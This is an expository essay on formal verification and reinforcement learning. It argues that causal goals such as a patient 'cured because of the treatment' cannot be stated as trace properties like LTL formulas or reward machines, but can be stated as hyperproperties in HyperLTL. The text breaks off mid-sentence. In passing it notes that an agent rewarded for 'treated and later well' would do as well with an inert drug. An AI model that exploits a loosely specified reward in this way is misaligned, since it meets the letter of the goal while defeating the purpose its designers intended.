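# Why causal and counterfactual goal conditions exceed trace-based temporal specifications

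## The cure example and the terms it needs

A temporal specification is a precise condition on how a system behaves over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" or "the program never writes to the network after it has read a file". Engineers write these conditions in temporal logics, which are formal languages with operators such as "next", "until" and "always". Software can then check whether a chip or program meets the condition, and can sometimes build a program that does. Researchers have also begun to use temporal logics to set tasks for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can (Finkbeiner and Siber, *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, 2023).

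Some goals can't be specified this way. Suppose a hospital wants its patient "cured because of the treatment, not through a side channel", where a side channel is any route to recovery other than the sanctioned one. A complete record of the case will show whether the patient received the treatment and whether the patient recovered. But "because" also involves a claim about what would have happened without the treatment, which the record doesn't contain because it never happened. Philosophers call such a claim a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different.

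The words "in this very case" make the hospital's goal a claim about a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates such claims, like "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year", from general causal claims, like "smoking causes lung cancer". A drug can work well in general and still have played no part in this patient's recovery.

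### Three systems that produce the same run

A small example shows the problem. A patient is ill. A doctor may give the treatment, *t*, and somebody may also give an unsanctioned second compound, *s*. One step later, the patient either is well, *r*, or isn't. The inputs are *t* and *s*, and the output is *r*.

The letter *r* means that the patient is in fact well. It does not stand for a lab result or the patient's own account. Many examples of badly specified goals depend on a bad measurement, such as a thermometer placed next to a radiator or a falsified chart, and better measurement would fix them. In this example, the record is accurate and includes everything observable, but the difficulty remains.

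Now take three versions of the world, each with its own rule for *r*, where 1 means that the event occurs and 0 that it doesn't:

- Drug system: *r* = *t*. The patient gets well exactly when the doctor gave the treatment.
- Recovery system: *r* = 1. The illness passes by itself, whatever anyone does.
- Side-channel system: *r* = *s*. The second compound does all the work, and the treatment is inert.

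Suppose the patient receives both *t* and *s*. In the drug system the patient is well at the next step, because *t* = 1. The patient is also well at the next step in the recovery system, and in the side-channel system too, because *s* = 1. If we write down at each step the set of things that are true, and assume that a patient who gets well stays well, all three systems produce

{*t*, *s*} {*r*} {*r*} {*r*} …

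All three systems produce the same sequence, but any adequate formal version of the hospital's goal must be met only in the drug system, where the treatment cured the patient. In the recovery system, the patient would have got well anyway, and in the side-channel system, *s* caused the recovery.

### Runs, trace properties and LTL

The standard vocabulary for such sequences is simple. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, take a trace, or run, to be an infinite sequence of states, where a state can hold whatever one cares to record. If the process stops, its last state simply repeats forever. A system is then a set of runs: all the ones it can produce. Each of the three systems above has four, one for each combination of inputs. The drug system's are

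- {*t*, *s*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- {*s*} { } { } …
- { } { } { } …

A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable runs. A system whose set of possible runs is *T* satisfies the property when *T* ⊆ *P*, that is, when every run it can produce is acceptable. The rule about files and network writes is a trace property, and so is the guarantee that each request eventually gets an answer. Both are trace properties because whether a run is acceptable depends only on that run.

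Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most familiar language for defining trace properties. Its formulas combine basic facts such as *t* or *r* using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X and U. X φ holds at a step if φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at a step if ψ holds then or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from the current one until ψ holds. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step.

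The nearest LTL comes to the hospital's goal is "treated, and later well":

F(*t* ∧ X F *r*)

On the shared run, *t* holds at step 0. Since *r* holds at step 1, F *r* also holds there, so X F *r* holds at step 0 and the formula is true. This calculation uses only the run, not the equation for *r*, so the result is the same in all three systems. The formula is true for the patient whom the treatment cured, the patient who would have recovered without any treatment, and the patient whom the other compound cured.

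Adding G¬*s* to the formula to ban the side channel makes it reject the shared run in all three systems, including the drug system, where the treatment cured the patient and *s* was a harmless extra. The patched formula still accepts the spontaneous recovery, because if nobody gives *s*, the run is {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} … in both the drug system and the recovery system.

Engineers meet versions of the recovery system. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, describe an arbiter, a component that shares a resource among several users who request it. A sensible arbiter grants access in response to requests, but a spurious one grants it to each user in turn, whether or not anybody has asked. The spurious arbiter still satisfies the usual specification, because every request eventually gets a grant. Coenen and colleagues note that automatic program construction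 can produce this design when its specification is poor. To find the fault, they take a run with a request and a grant, delete the request, keep the other user's requests unchanged, and see that the grant still comes.

No formula can distinguish the systems by the run they share, because whether a run satisfies a formula doesn't depend on which system produced it. Coenen and colleagues also prove the stronger result that no trace property holds of exactly those systems in which a given candidate caused a given effect on a given run.

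### More memory, same run

Adding operators that look backwards, such as "yesterday" and "since", doesn't let LTL express anything new, because every formula that uses them has an equivalent one that doesn't, as noted in *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021). They do make the order of events easy to state, for example that the patient is well now and had been ill ever since receiving *t*. Finite automata can express more than LTL. A finite automaton has finitely many internal states and moves from one to another as it reads the run step by step. The sets of infinite runs that such automata can recognise are the ω-regular properties. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular property, but LTL cannot express all of them. Finkbeiner and Siber's example is the condition that an event eventually happens at an odd-numbered step, which a very small automaton can check.

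The same idea appears in reinforcement learning. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) assigns a numerical reward to each backward-looking formula and gives it whenever the sequence of states so far satisfies that formula. This allows, for example, rewarding an event only the first time it happens. A reward machine, described in detail in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), is a finite automaton that issues rewards based on the run so far. Its input comes from a labelling function, which maps each of the agent's moves to the set of named events that just occurred. In the paper's office example, the machine stays in one state until the agent has picked up coffee, moves to another, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent then reaches the office without having stepped on a decoration. A machine for the cure would be just as simple. It would wait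 for *t*, then for *r*, and then give a reward of 1. It could also withhold the reward if the patient was already well before the treatment. On the shared run, it gives a reward of 1 in all three systems.

Researchers have since given reward machines more memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, which lets the machine reward an agent that leaves a maze by retracing its own path. Counting reward automata, an earlier design, use counters instead, and with two or more counters they can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. The extra computing power doesn't help here, because the input is still the labelled run, which is the same in all three cases. Adding a label meaning "cured by *t*" would make the machine work, but whoever wrote the labelling function would already have had to settle the causal question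 by some other means.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use "counterfactual" in a different sense, for a learning method that computes, after each step, what reward the machine would have given had it been in another internal state. This speeds up learning a good deal. The method keeps the environment's actual response fixed, so it never has to work out how the patient would have fared without the drug.

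### The equation that the run leaves out

What distinguishes the three systems is the rule for *r*. A structural causal model is a way to write such rules down so that one can calculate with them. In Halpern's presentation the model has two kinds of variables. Background factors (he calls them exogenous) get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that fixes its value from the remaining ones. For the cure example, let *a* be whatever makes the doctor decide to treat and *b* whatever leads somebody to give the second compound. Then the drug system is

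*t* = *a*, *s* = *b*, *r* = *t*

and the other two differ only in the last equation. As long as no variable depends on itself by some roundabout route, a choice of values for *a* and *b* settles everything else.

The equals sign here has a direction, since *r* takes its value from *t* and not the reverse. Curing the patient by other means would not make it true that the doctor had given the treatment. We can see the direction when we intervene on a variable, which means replacing its usual equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the gas and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match is an intervention on the flame, and it changes how the meat cooks but not the setting of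 the gas knob.

Interventions let us compute counterfactuals. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines "*Y* would have been *y* had *X* been *x*" as true when *y* is the solution for *Y* in the model with *X* set to *x* and the background factors kept at their actual values. To compute this, he uses the evidence to work out the background factors (abduction), carries out the intervention (action), and solves the altered equations (prediction).

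In the shared run the patient received both compounds, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. To find what would have happened had the doctor withheld *t*, we keep these values and replace the equation *t* = *a* with *t* = 0. The equation *s* = *b* stays, so the patient still gets the second compound. In the drug system, *r* = *t* = 0 and the patient stays ill. In the recovery system, *r* = 1 as before. In the side-channel system, *r* = *s* = 1 and the patient still recovers. The same procedure with *s* in place of *t* gives the other counterfactual column.

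| System | Equation | *r* on the shared run | *r* had the doctor withheld *t* | *r* had nobody given *s* | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | *r* = *t* | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Recovery | *r* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Side-channel | *r* = *s* | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The column for the shared run is constant, and the column for withholding *t* is 0 exactly where the goal is met. The goal relies on what lawyers call the "but-for" test. In Halpern's formal version, *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an effect if both occurred and the effect would not have occurred under at least one other value of *X*. So *t* is a but-for cause of the cure in the drug system, *s* is one in the side-channel system, and neither is one in the recovery system. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same effect, but none of these three systems has a backup cause.

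This calculation is easy to confuse with another that sounds almost the same. Pearl illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To assess the first, we keep the fact that Kennedy died and look for another killer. To assess the second, we go back to before the shooting, suppose that Oswald doesn't shoot, and leave open whether Kennedy dies. The hospital's question is of the second kind. If we keep *r* fixed while supposing that *t* did not happen, we will always conclude that something else must have cured the patient, even in the drug system, where nothing else could have.

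Real treatments also take time, so an intervention needs a date. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, consider a medicine that works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days, and they index each intervention by the step at which it happens. If a patient takes it on days 1 and 2 only and is well from day 3, then cancelling either dose leaves the patient ill, so each dose is a but-for cause of the recovery. The cure example has only one occasion for *t*, so the index can stay implicit.

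### Why a perfect trial would not settle it

With the toy systems, one could find the answer without equations by running the system again with the same inputs minus *t*, but a patient's treatment can't be rerun this way. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into layers called seeing, doing and imagining. "Will my vehicle avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a question about doing, and experiments can answer it. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about imagining, since it asks what would have happened given that something else in fact occurred. The hospital's goal also belongs to the imagining layer. Pearl notes that no experiment can directly measure the fraction of patients who recovered under treatment and would not have recovered without it, because nobody can test the same patient both ways.

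Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated ones. Two different populations could produce this result. In the first, half the people recover with or without the treatment and the rest never recover, so the treatment cured nobody. In the second, half recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it, so the treatment cured every treated patient who recovered. The trial's results would be the same in both populations, however many patients it enrolled, but for a treated patient who is now well, the hospital's goal fails in the first population and holds in the second.

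## Why no condition on a single run can express "because"

Let *f* be a test for the hospital's goal, a function that takes a complete run and returns "met" or "not met". The drug, recovery and side-channel systems share the run τ = {*t*, *s*} {*r*} {*r*} …. The right verdict on τ is "met" in the drug system and "not met" in the other two. But *f*(τ) is the same in all three systems, so the test is wrong either in the drug system or in both of the others.

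Randomizing the test doesn't help much. If it returns "met" on τ with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in the drug system and *p* in the recovery system, so in at least one of them it is wrong with probability at least 1/2.

This argument makes no assumption about how *f* works, which is why memory, past operators and stronger automata change nothing. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of setting an objective for a learning agent. Their list includes LTL formulas, reward machines and, far more generally, every function from runs to real numbers. That last class contains functions that no computer could evaluate, and each of them still assigns one number to τ. (More than half of the 17 score or rank an agent's whole policy, its rule for choosing actions, instead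 of averaging a score for each run. The argument doesn't touch those.)

Researchers disagree about whether LTL is more expressive than reward machines. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks LTL higher because reward machines cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. Subramani and colleagues compare the formalisms by how each orders policies, and prove that each can express a task the other can't. The ranking doesn't matter for the hospital's goal, since both formalisms take the same run as input.

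Editing the record of a run doesn't show what the system would have done differently. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes a method, due to Meng and Alrajeh, that edits records in this way. Given a finite run that violates a formula, they look for a minimal set of entries whose reversal, from true to false or from false to true, makes the formula true. They call that set a cause of the violation. For example, the run {*t*, *s*} {*r*} violates the formula "nobody is treated and later well", ¬F(*t* ∧ X F *r*). Deleting either *t* or *r* makes the formula true, so each is a cause, while *s* is not. The result is the same in all three systems, including the side-channel system, where *t* did nothing. When we delete *t* from the record, *r* stays where it was, because no equation recomputes it. The method explains why a formula is false of a run,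 which is useful for debugging, but it doesn't explain why the system produced that run.

The argument assumes that different systems can produce the same run. Writing the equation for *r* into every state would make their runs differ, but, as with a label meaning "cured by *t*", somebody would have to know the answer first. Extra measurements help by revealing intermediate steps that some systems could not have produced. But a condition on a single run still cannot distinguish two systems that agree on every recorded step and differ in what would have happened otherwise.

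### The same log from two programs

Security researchers met this problem in audit logs. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) wanted to work out whom to hold accountable when a security protocol fails. Someone who broke the rules did not necessarily cause the failure. In their example, from the film *Flight*, a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before take-off and the plane then goes into a dive, but the dive turns out to be the fault of maintenance staff who had not replaced a part.

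In their main example, a user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's public key is genuine. The user's program sends the password if at least two notaries vouch for the key. An attacker has substituted a different key, all three notaries falsely vouch for it, and the attacker gets into the account.

To find the causes, Datta and colleagues need the programs as well as the log. They first cut the log down to a minimal part that guarantees the break-in. Then they choose a set of actions from that part, replace the other actions in the programs with dummies that return arbitrary values, and consider every run of the altered programs that contains the chosen actions. If the break-in happens on all of those runs, and no smaller set guarantees it, the chosen actions are a cause. Two false answers are enough to fool the user, so the method finds three causes, each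 with a different pair of notaries.

Datta and colleagues assert that "actual causation is not a trace property", because finding the causes of a violation requires looking at counterfactual runs. They give no proof. Coenen and colleagues, who call the claim a conjecture, later proved it.

A small change to the notary example strengthens the argument. In the programming language that Datta and colleagues use, a successful check isn't recorded in the trace. So if we delete the line that makes the user's program require two matching answers, the altered program produces exactly the same trace as the original when all three notaries vouch for the key. The break-in needed two false answers in the original, but in the altered version the user would have sent the password whatever the notaries replied, so their lies didn't cause the break-in. An auditor who has only the trace can't tell which program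 the user was running.

The reason Datta and colleagues give is weaker than it looks, because a condition that mentions other runs can sometimes be replaced by one that doesn't. For example, a system meets the condition "the patient recovers in this run and in every other run of the system" on all its runs exactly when every run contains a recovery, which is a trace property. A proof has to show that causal conditions cannot be replaced in this way.

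### The two-system proof

There is also a gap in the shared-run argument. Engineers usually apply a trace property to a whole system, and the drug system as a whole doesn't have the same runs as the recovery system. Consider the formula

(*s* ∧ ¬*t*) → X ¬*r*

or "a patient who gets only the second compound is not well at the next step". All four runs of the drug system satisfy it. The recovery and side-channel systems both have the run {*s*} {*r*} {*r*} …, which violates it. So this trace property does separate the drug system from the other two, although it is true of the shared run in all three. Perhaps a cleverer one would separate all systems in which a candidate caused an effect from all systems in which it didn't.

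Theorem 6 of Coenen and colleagues rules this out. They take a candidate cause *C*, which is a condition on the inputs, and an effect *E*, which is a condition on the outputs. For *C* to have caused *E* on a run τ of a system *T*, three things must hold:

- *C* and *E* are both true of τ.
- Whenever we change the inputs just enough to make *C* false, there is some resulting run on which *E* is false.
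- No condition stricter than *C* also passes these two tests.

The second test also allows some outputs to be reset to their actual values, which handles backup causes but doesn't affect the proof. The theorem is that there is no trace property *P* such that, for every system *T* that has τ among its runs, *T* satisfies *P* exactly when *C* caused *E* on τ in *T*.

The proof needs one input, *a*, one output, *e*, and the run τ = { } {*e*} {*e*} …. The candidate cause *C* is that *a* is absent at the first step, and the effect *E* is that *e* eventually occurs. An absence can be a cause in the ordinary sense, as when a plant survives because nobody sprayed it with weedkiller. The two systems are these:

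- *T*₁ has no inputs. It outputs nothing at the first step and *e* at every later step, so τ is its only run.
- *T*₂ has the input *a*. If *a* is absent at the first step, *T*₂ outputs *e* from the second step on, whatever inputs follow. If *a* is present at the first step, *T*₂ never outputs *e*.

Now suppose that a suitable *P* exists.

1. In *T*₂, *C* caused *E* on τ, because if somebody had supplied *a* at the first step, *e* would never have occurred. So *T*₂ satisfies *P*, which means that every run of *T*₂ is in *P*.
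2. The only run of *T*₁ is τ, which is also a run of *T*₂. So τ is in *P*, and *T*₁ satisfies *P* too.
3. By the assumption about *P*, *C* must then have caused *E* on τ in *T*₁. But in *T*₁ there is no way to avoid *e*, so *C* did not cause it. This is a contradiction, and no such *P* exists.

The second step uses the fact that a trace property still holds after runs are removed. If *T* ⊆ *P* and *T*′ ⊆ *T*, then *T*′ ⊆ *P*. As Clarkson and Schneider explain, this lets a programmer refine a loose specification step by step, permitting fewer behaviours each time, without breaking any trace property that already held. But removing runs can make a causal claim false. If we start with *T*₂ and remove every run in which *a* prevents *e*, the absence of *a* is no longer a cause of anything.

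A trace property can therefore rule out runs, but it cannot require a system to have a run of a given kind. Causal claims need such a requirement, because *C* can have caused *E* only if the system is capable of a run on which *E* fails.

A trace property can express part of "because". In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) define a sufficient reason for an effect as a set of input events on a run such that every run with those events also has the effect. That "*t* is enough for *r*" is a trace property, which LTL expresses as *t* → X *r*. But *t* is also enough for *r* in the recovery system, where *r* happens whatever the input. For a more informative answer, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe look for a minimal sufficient reason, one from which nothing can be dropped. On the shared run this is *t* in the drug system, *s* in the side-channel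 system and the empty set in the recovery system, which answers the hospital's question. Trace properties can't express minimality in general, because *t* is needed only if the system has some run on which *r* fails.

The theorem is worded slightly too broadly. It seems to cover every choice of *C*, *E* and τ, but the proof gives only one, and a suitable *P* does exist for some others. For instance, if *E* is false of τ, then *C* never caused *E* on τ, and the empty set of runs works as *P* because no system satisfies it. The one case in the proof is still enough to rule out any general method for turning causal conditions into trace properties.

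### The same inputs in both systems

One possible objection is that *T*₁ has no input *a*, so it is odd to ask what *a* would have done there. This objection has some force, because Coenen and colleagues require a system to accept every combination of its inputs at every step. If we give *T*₁ an input *a* that it ignores, it gains runs that begin {*a*} {*e*}, which *T*₂ lacks. The runs of *T*₁ are then no longer a subset of those of *T*₂, and the second step of the proof fails.

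A different pair of systems repairs it. Leave *s* aside for the moment, and imagine an "open" system in which a treated patient always gets well and an untreated patient may or may not. Its runs are

- {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- { } {*r*} {*r*} …
- { } { } { } …

The recovery system has the same input and only the first two of these runs. For the treated patient, *t* caused *r* in the open system by the definition of Coenen and colleagues, because the patient stays ill on some run without *t*. The recovery system has no such run, so *t* did not cause *r* there. But every run of the recovery system is also a run of the open system, so the recovery system satisfies every trace property that the open system satisfies. This is the same contradiction as before, so it does not depend on a difference in inputs.

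The word "some" in the definition does matter. A stricter definition would say that the treatment cured the patient only if the patient would certainly have stayed ill without it. Under that definition, *t* isn't a cause in the open system either, so the new pair proves nothing. In this example, the trace property ¬*t* → X ¬*r*, "no untreated patient gets well", expresses the stricter definition.

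The new pair also needs a system in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Many models don't allow this. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, for example, use machines in which the current state and input determine the next state and the output. Such a machine has exactly one run for each sequence of inputs. If two of these machines have the same inputs, neither can have all the other's runs plus extra ones, so an argument that removes runs doesn't work for them.

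That is why (*s* ∧ ¬*t*) → X ¬*r* worked well earlier. In the three cure systems, the inputs determine the outcome, and the only alternative to giving *t* is not giving it. Requiring the patient to stay ill in that alternative is therefore the same as ruling out recovery there. Among systems this simple, the formula holds in exactly those where *t* was a but-for cause on the shared run.

Fixed outcomes don't rescue trace properties in general, though. Let the doctor choose between a full dose, a half dose and no dose, and suppose that the patient had the full dose and is well. Halpern's but-for test asks whether the patient would have stayed ill under at least one other choice. Here are three systems, each with one outcome per dose:

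| System | Full dose | Half dose | No dose | Full dose a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug | well | well | ill | yes |
| Harmful half dose | well | ill | well | yes |
| Recovery | well | well | well | no |

The recovery system has three runs, and the patient recovers in all of them. It shares the full-dose and half-dose runs with the ordinary drug system, and the no-dose run with the system where the half dose is harmful. Any trace property that holds of those two systems therefore contains all three runs of the recovery system, so it holds of that system too. This means no trace property can pick out the systems in which the full dose was a but-for cause, even though all three systems are deterministic and have the same inputs.

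It is reasonable to doubt that the full dose cured anybody in the middle row, where patients recover even with no dose. If we compare the full dose only with no dose, the middle row becomes a "no" and a trace property can express the test again. So the result holds for tests that a system can pass in more than one way, because a failure under any one of several alternatives is enough, and not for every causal test. Halpern's test and the definition of Coenen and colleagues are both of this kind.

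Even in the favourable cases, one checks the property against the whole system. The treated patient's run satisfies the formula (*s* ∧ ¬*t*) → X ¬*r* in every system that contains it, because that patient had *t*. Showing that the recovery system violates the formula requires looking at a patient who had *s* without *t*.

### One known system, or all of them

If we already know a system, we can write down the right set of runs for it. Given a system *T*, let *P*ₜ be the set of all runs of *T* on which the treatment cured the patient. This is a set of runs, so it is a trace property by definition. In the drug system, *P*ₜ contains the two runs on which the doctor gave *t*. Those are exactly the runs that satisfy F(*t* ∧ X F *r*), "treated and later well", so the naive formula is correct there. In the recovery and side-channel systems, *P*ₜ is empty.

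Everything turns on the order of the quantifiers:

- For every system there is a set of runs that gives the right verdicts in it. This is true.
- There is a set of runs that gives the right verdicts in every system. This is false, as the shared run shows.

Families of systems lie between these cases, where one knows something about the environment but not everything. A single set of runs works for a whole family exactly when no run occurs in two of its members with different verdicts. In that case, we can pool the sets for the individual systems. A hospital that could rule out the recovery and side-channel systems, say from earlier studies, could use an ordinary temporal formula.

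For a known system, *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that takes the system, one of its runs and an ω-regular effect, and constructs an ω-regular cause. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that the cause is often of the same type as the effect. For example, if the effect is a safety property, which means roughly that something bad never happens, then so is its cause. These results are consistent with Theorem 6 because, although a cause can be a temporal property, no temporal property captures, across all systems, the fact that it is the cause.

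Comparisons of formalisms can obscure this distinction. Subramani and colleagues count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Under this definition, the designer may choose a different specification for each environment. The measure is reasonable, but a formalism can score well on it without having any single specification that works across environments.

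In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. The reward for a modal task depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, while an ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function makes no difference.

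They also argue that a match in each separate environment is not enough. To build the ordinary reward for their example, a designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can get back, but much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. The list could also be wrong if an agent trains in a simulator and then works in the real world. The hospital's goal is harder still because it concerns what would have happened to this patient. The transition function describes what can happen and how often, but when chance plays a part, those frequencies don't determine what would have happened, as in the trial with two possible populations.

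Anyone who writes a goal before knowing the environment faces this problem. The hospital has to state what it wants before it knows whether the illness passes by itself. If it chooses "treated and later well" and the illness does pass by itself, the formula will be true of every treated patient, even though none of them recovered because of the treatment. An agent rewarded for satisfying the formula would do as well with an inert drug as with a real one. The hospital could not find the mistake from the treated patients' records alone. It would have to compare them with the records of untreated patients who also recovered.

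## Hyperproperties: conditions that compare runs

A hospital that compares treated patients with untreated ones is testing a set of runs, and whether one run is acceptable can depend on which others are in the set. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on sets of runs a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of sets of runs, and a system whose set of runs is *T* satisfies *H* when *T* ∈ *H*. The system satisfies a trace property *P* when *T* ⊆ *P*, so every trace property *P* is equivalent to the hyperproperty that contains all subsets of *P*.

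Not every hyperproperty is a trace property, as an example about response times in Clarkson and Schneider's "Hyperproperties" shows. "In each run, the mean response time is under a second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is under a second" isn't, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the other runs are fast.

### Noninterference

Most of the early work on such conditions came from computer security. Noninterference requires that when people with and without security clearance share a system, nothing the cleared users do affects what the others see. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, every run of the system must have a counterpart among the system's runs that has no secret inputs and the same public inputs and outputs. A single log isn't enough to establish this, because the counterpart is a different run.

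In the cure example, let *t* be the secret input, *s* a public input and *r* the public output. The recovery and side-channel systems satisfy noninterference because removing *t* from any of their runs does not change *r*. Someone who sees only *s* and *r* therefore learns nothing about who had the treatment. The drug system violates noninterference because a patient who gets well without *s* must have had *t*.

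Noninterference therefore amounts to the claim that *t* has no effect on *r*. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Tschantz, Datta and colleagues translate a system into structural equations and prove that it has interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of public inputs, intervening on the secret inputs changes the probabilities of the public outputs.

So the hospital wants interference, which security engineers try to prevent, but its condition must also specify the direction of the effect. If the treatment were a poison, with *r* = ¬*t*, it would interfere with recovery just as much as a cure does.

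### HyperLTL

Clarkson and Schneider defined hyperproperties without giving a logic for them. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, supplied one, HyperLTL, by putting quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula. Writing *a*(τ) for "*a* holds on run τ", the grammar is

φ ::= ∃τ. φ | ∀τ. φ | ψ

ψ ::= *a*(τ) | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The first line introduces the quantifiers, and the second is LTL with a run attached to each basic fact. Evaluating a formula requires the system's set of runs *T* and an assignment, which maps each variable to the run it currently stands for.

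- *a*(τ) holds at step *i* if *a* is true at step *i* of the run assigned to τ.
- ∃τ. φ holds if φ holds for at least one choice of τ from *T*, and ∀τ. φ holds if φ holds for every choice.
- X and U move along all the assigned runs together, one step at a time.

F and G are abbreviations, as before. Older logics such as CTL\* also quantify over runs, but as Clarkson and colleagues point out, a second quantifier in CTL\* makes the formula lose sight of the first run. HyperLTL keeps both in view. This is enough to express noninference, a close relative of noninterference:

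∀τ ∃τ′. G(¬*t*(τ′) ∧ (*s*(τ) ↔ *s*(τ′)) ∧ (*r*(τ) ↔ *r*(τ′)))

For every run τ there must be a run τ′ without the treatment that agrees with τ on *s* and *r* at every step.

### The but-for formula

The but-for test needs a counterpart with a different outcome. If a treated patient got well, there should be a run with the same other inputs in which the patient had no treatment and stayed ill:

∀τ ∃τ′. (*t*(τ) ∧ F *r*(τ)) → (¬*t*(τ′) ∧ G(*s*(τ) ↔ *s*(τ′)) ∧ G¬*r*(τ′))

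Untreated runs, and treated runs without a recovery, make the "if" part false and so need no counterpart. That leaves the treated patients who got well:

| System | Treated and well | Same *s*, no *t* | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | {*t*, *s*} {*r*} … | {*s*} { } … | true |
| | {*t*} {*r*} … | { } { } … | |
| Recovery | {*t*, *s*} {*r*} … | {*s*} {*r*} … | false |
| | {*t*} {*r*} … | { } {*r*} … | |
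| Side-channel | {*t*, *s*} {*r*} … | {*s*} {*r*} … | false |

A trace property could also separate these three systems, but the but-for formula also works where trace properties provably fail. In the "open" system, where an untreated patient may or may not recover, the treated run has the counterpart { } { } …, so the formula (without its clause about *s*) is true. In the recovery system the formula is false, although every trace property that holds of the open system holds there too. In the three-dose example, with "*t*" replaced by "full dose", the formula is true for the ordinary drug and for the drug with the harmful half dose, and false when everyone recovers.

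The formula is also a weak condition, because the truth of a HyperLTL formula depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose that 99 in 100 untreated patients in the open system recover. The set of runs is the same as if 1 in 100 did, so the formula is still true, even though nearly all the treated patients would probably have recovered anyway. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists several extensions that can compare probabilities, such as HyperPCTL.

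The formula also comes out true for the poison. Nobody who takes it gets well, so there is no run that needs a counterpart. To rule this out one can add that some treated patient recovers. Coenen (2019), in *Causality and Hyperproperties*, builds this into a definition of cause: there is a run in which the cause and the effect both occur, and a similar run in which neither does. In HyperLTL that is

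∃τ ∃τ′. *t*(τ) ∧ F *r*(τ) ∧ ¬*t*(τ′) ∧ G(*s*(τ) ↔ *s*(τ′)) ∧ G¬*r*(τ′)

This is true in the drug system and false in the poison system and the other two. But a single cure anywhere in a system makes it true.

### All patients, or this one

Consider a clinic that sees mild cases, which clear up by themselves, and severe cases, which only the drug cures. Write *m* for a mild case, recorded at the start, so that *r* = *t* ∨ *m*. The clinic's runs are

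- {*t*, *m*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- {*m*} {*r*} {*r*} …
- { } { } { } …

With *m* in place of *s*, the but-for formula is false here, because a treated mild case would have recovered anyway. Coenen's version is true, because of the severe cases. Neither formula can be used to determine whether the drug caused a particular patient's recovery. It did if the patient's case was severe, regardless of what happened in the mild cases, and it didn't if the case was mild.

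For a verdict on one patient, we leave τ without a quantifier:

*t*(τ) ∧ F *r*(τ) ∧ ∃τ′. (¬*t*(τ′) ∧ G(*m*(τ) ↔ *m*(τ′)) ∧ G¬*r*(τ′))

Clarkson and colleagues call a formula closed if a quantifier binds every run variable in it. This one is open, so it has no truth value until we supply a run for τ. It is true for the severe patient's run {*t*} {*r*} … and false for the mild patient's. The formula uses "and" in place of the arrow because, with the arrow, every untreated patient's run would satisfy it.

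The verdict now depends on the system as well as the run, because the system determines which runs τ′ can stand for. On the run that the drug, recovery and side-channel systems share (with *s* back in place of *m*), the open formula gives "yes" in the drug system and "no" in the other two.

An open formula can be awkward, since model checkers, the programs that test a system against a formula, usually expect closed ones. Coenen and colleagues face this problem when they check causes on a given run, and they solve it by describing the run inside the formula. This works for any run that consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop. The shared run is one: *t* and *s* at the first step, then *r* forever. So we can write

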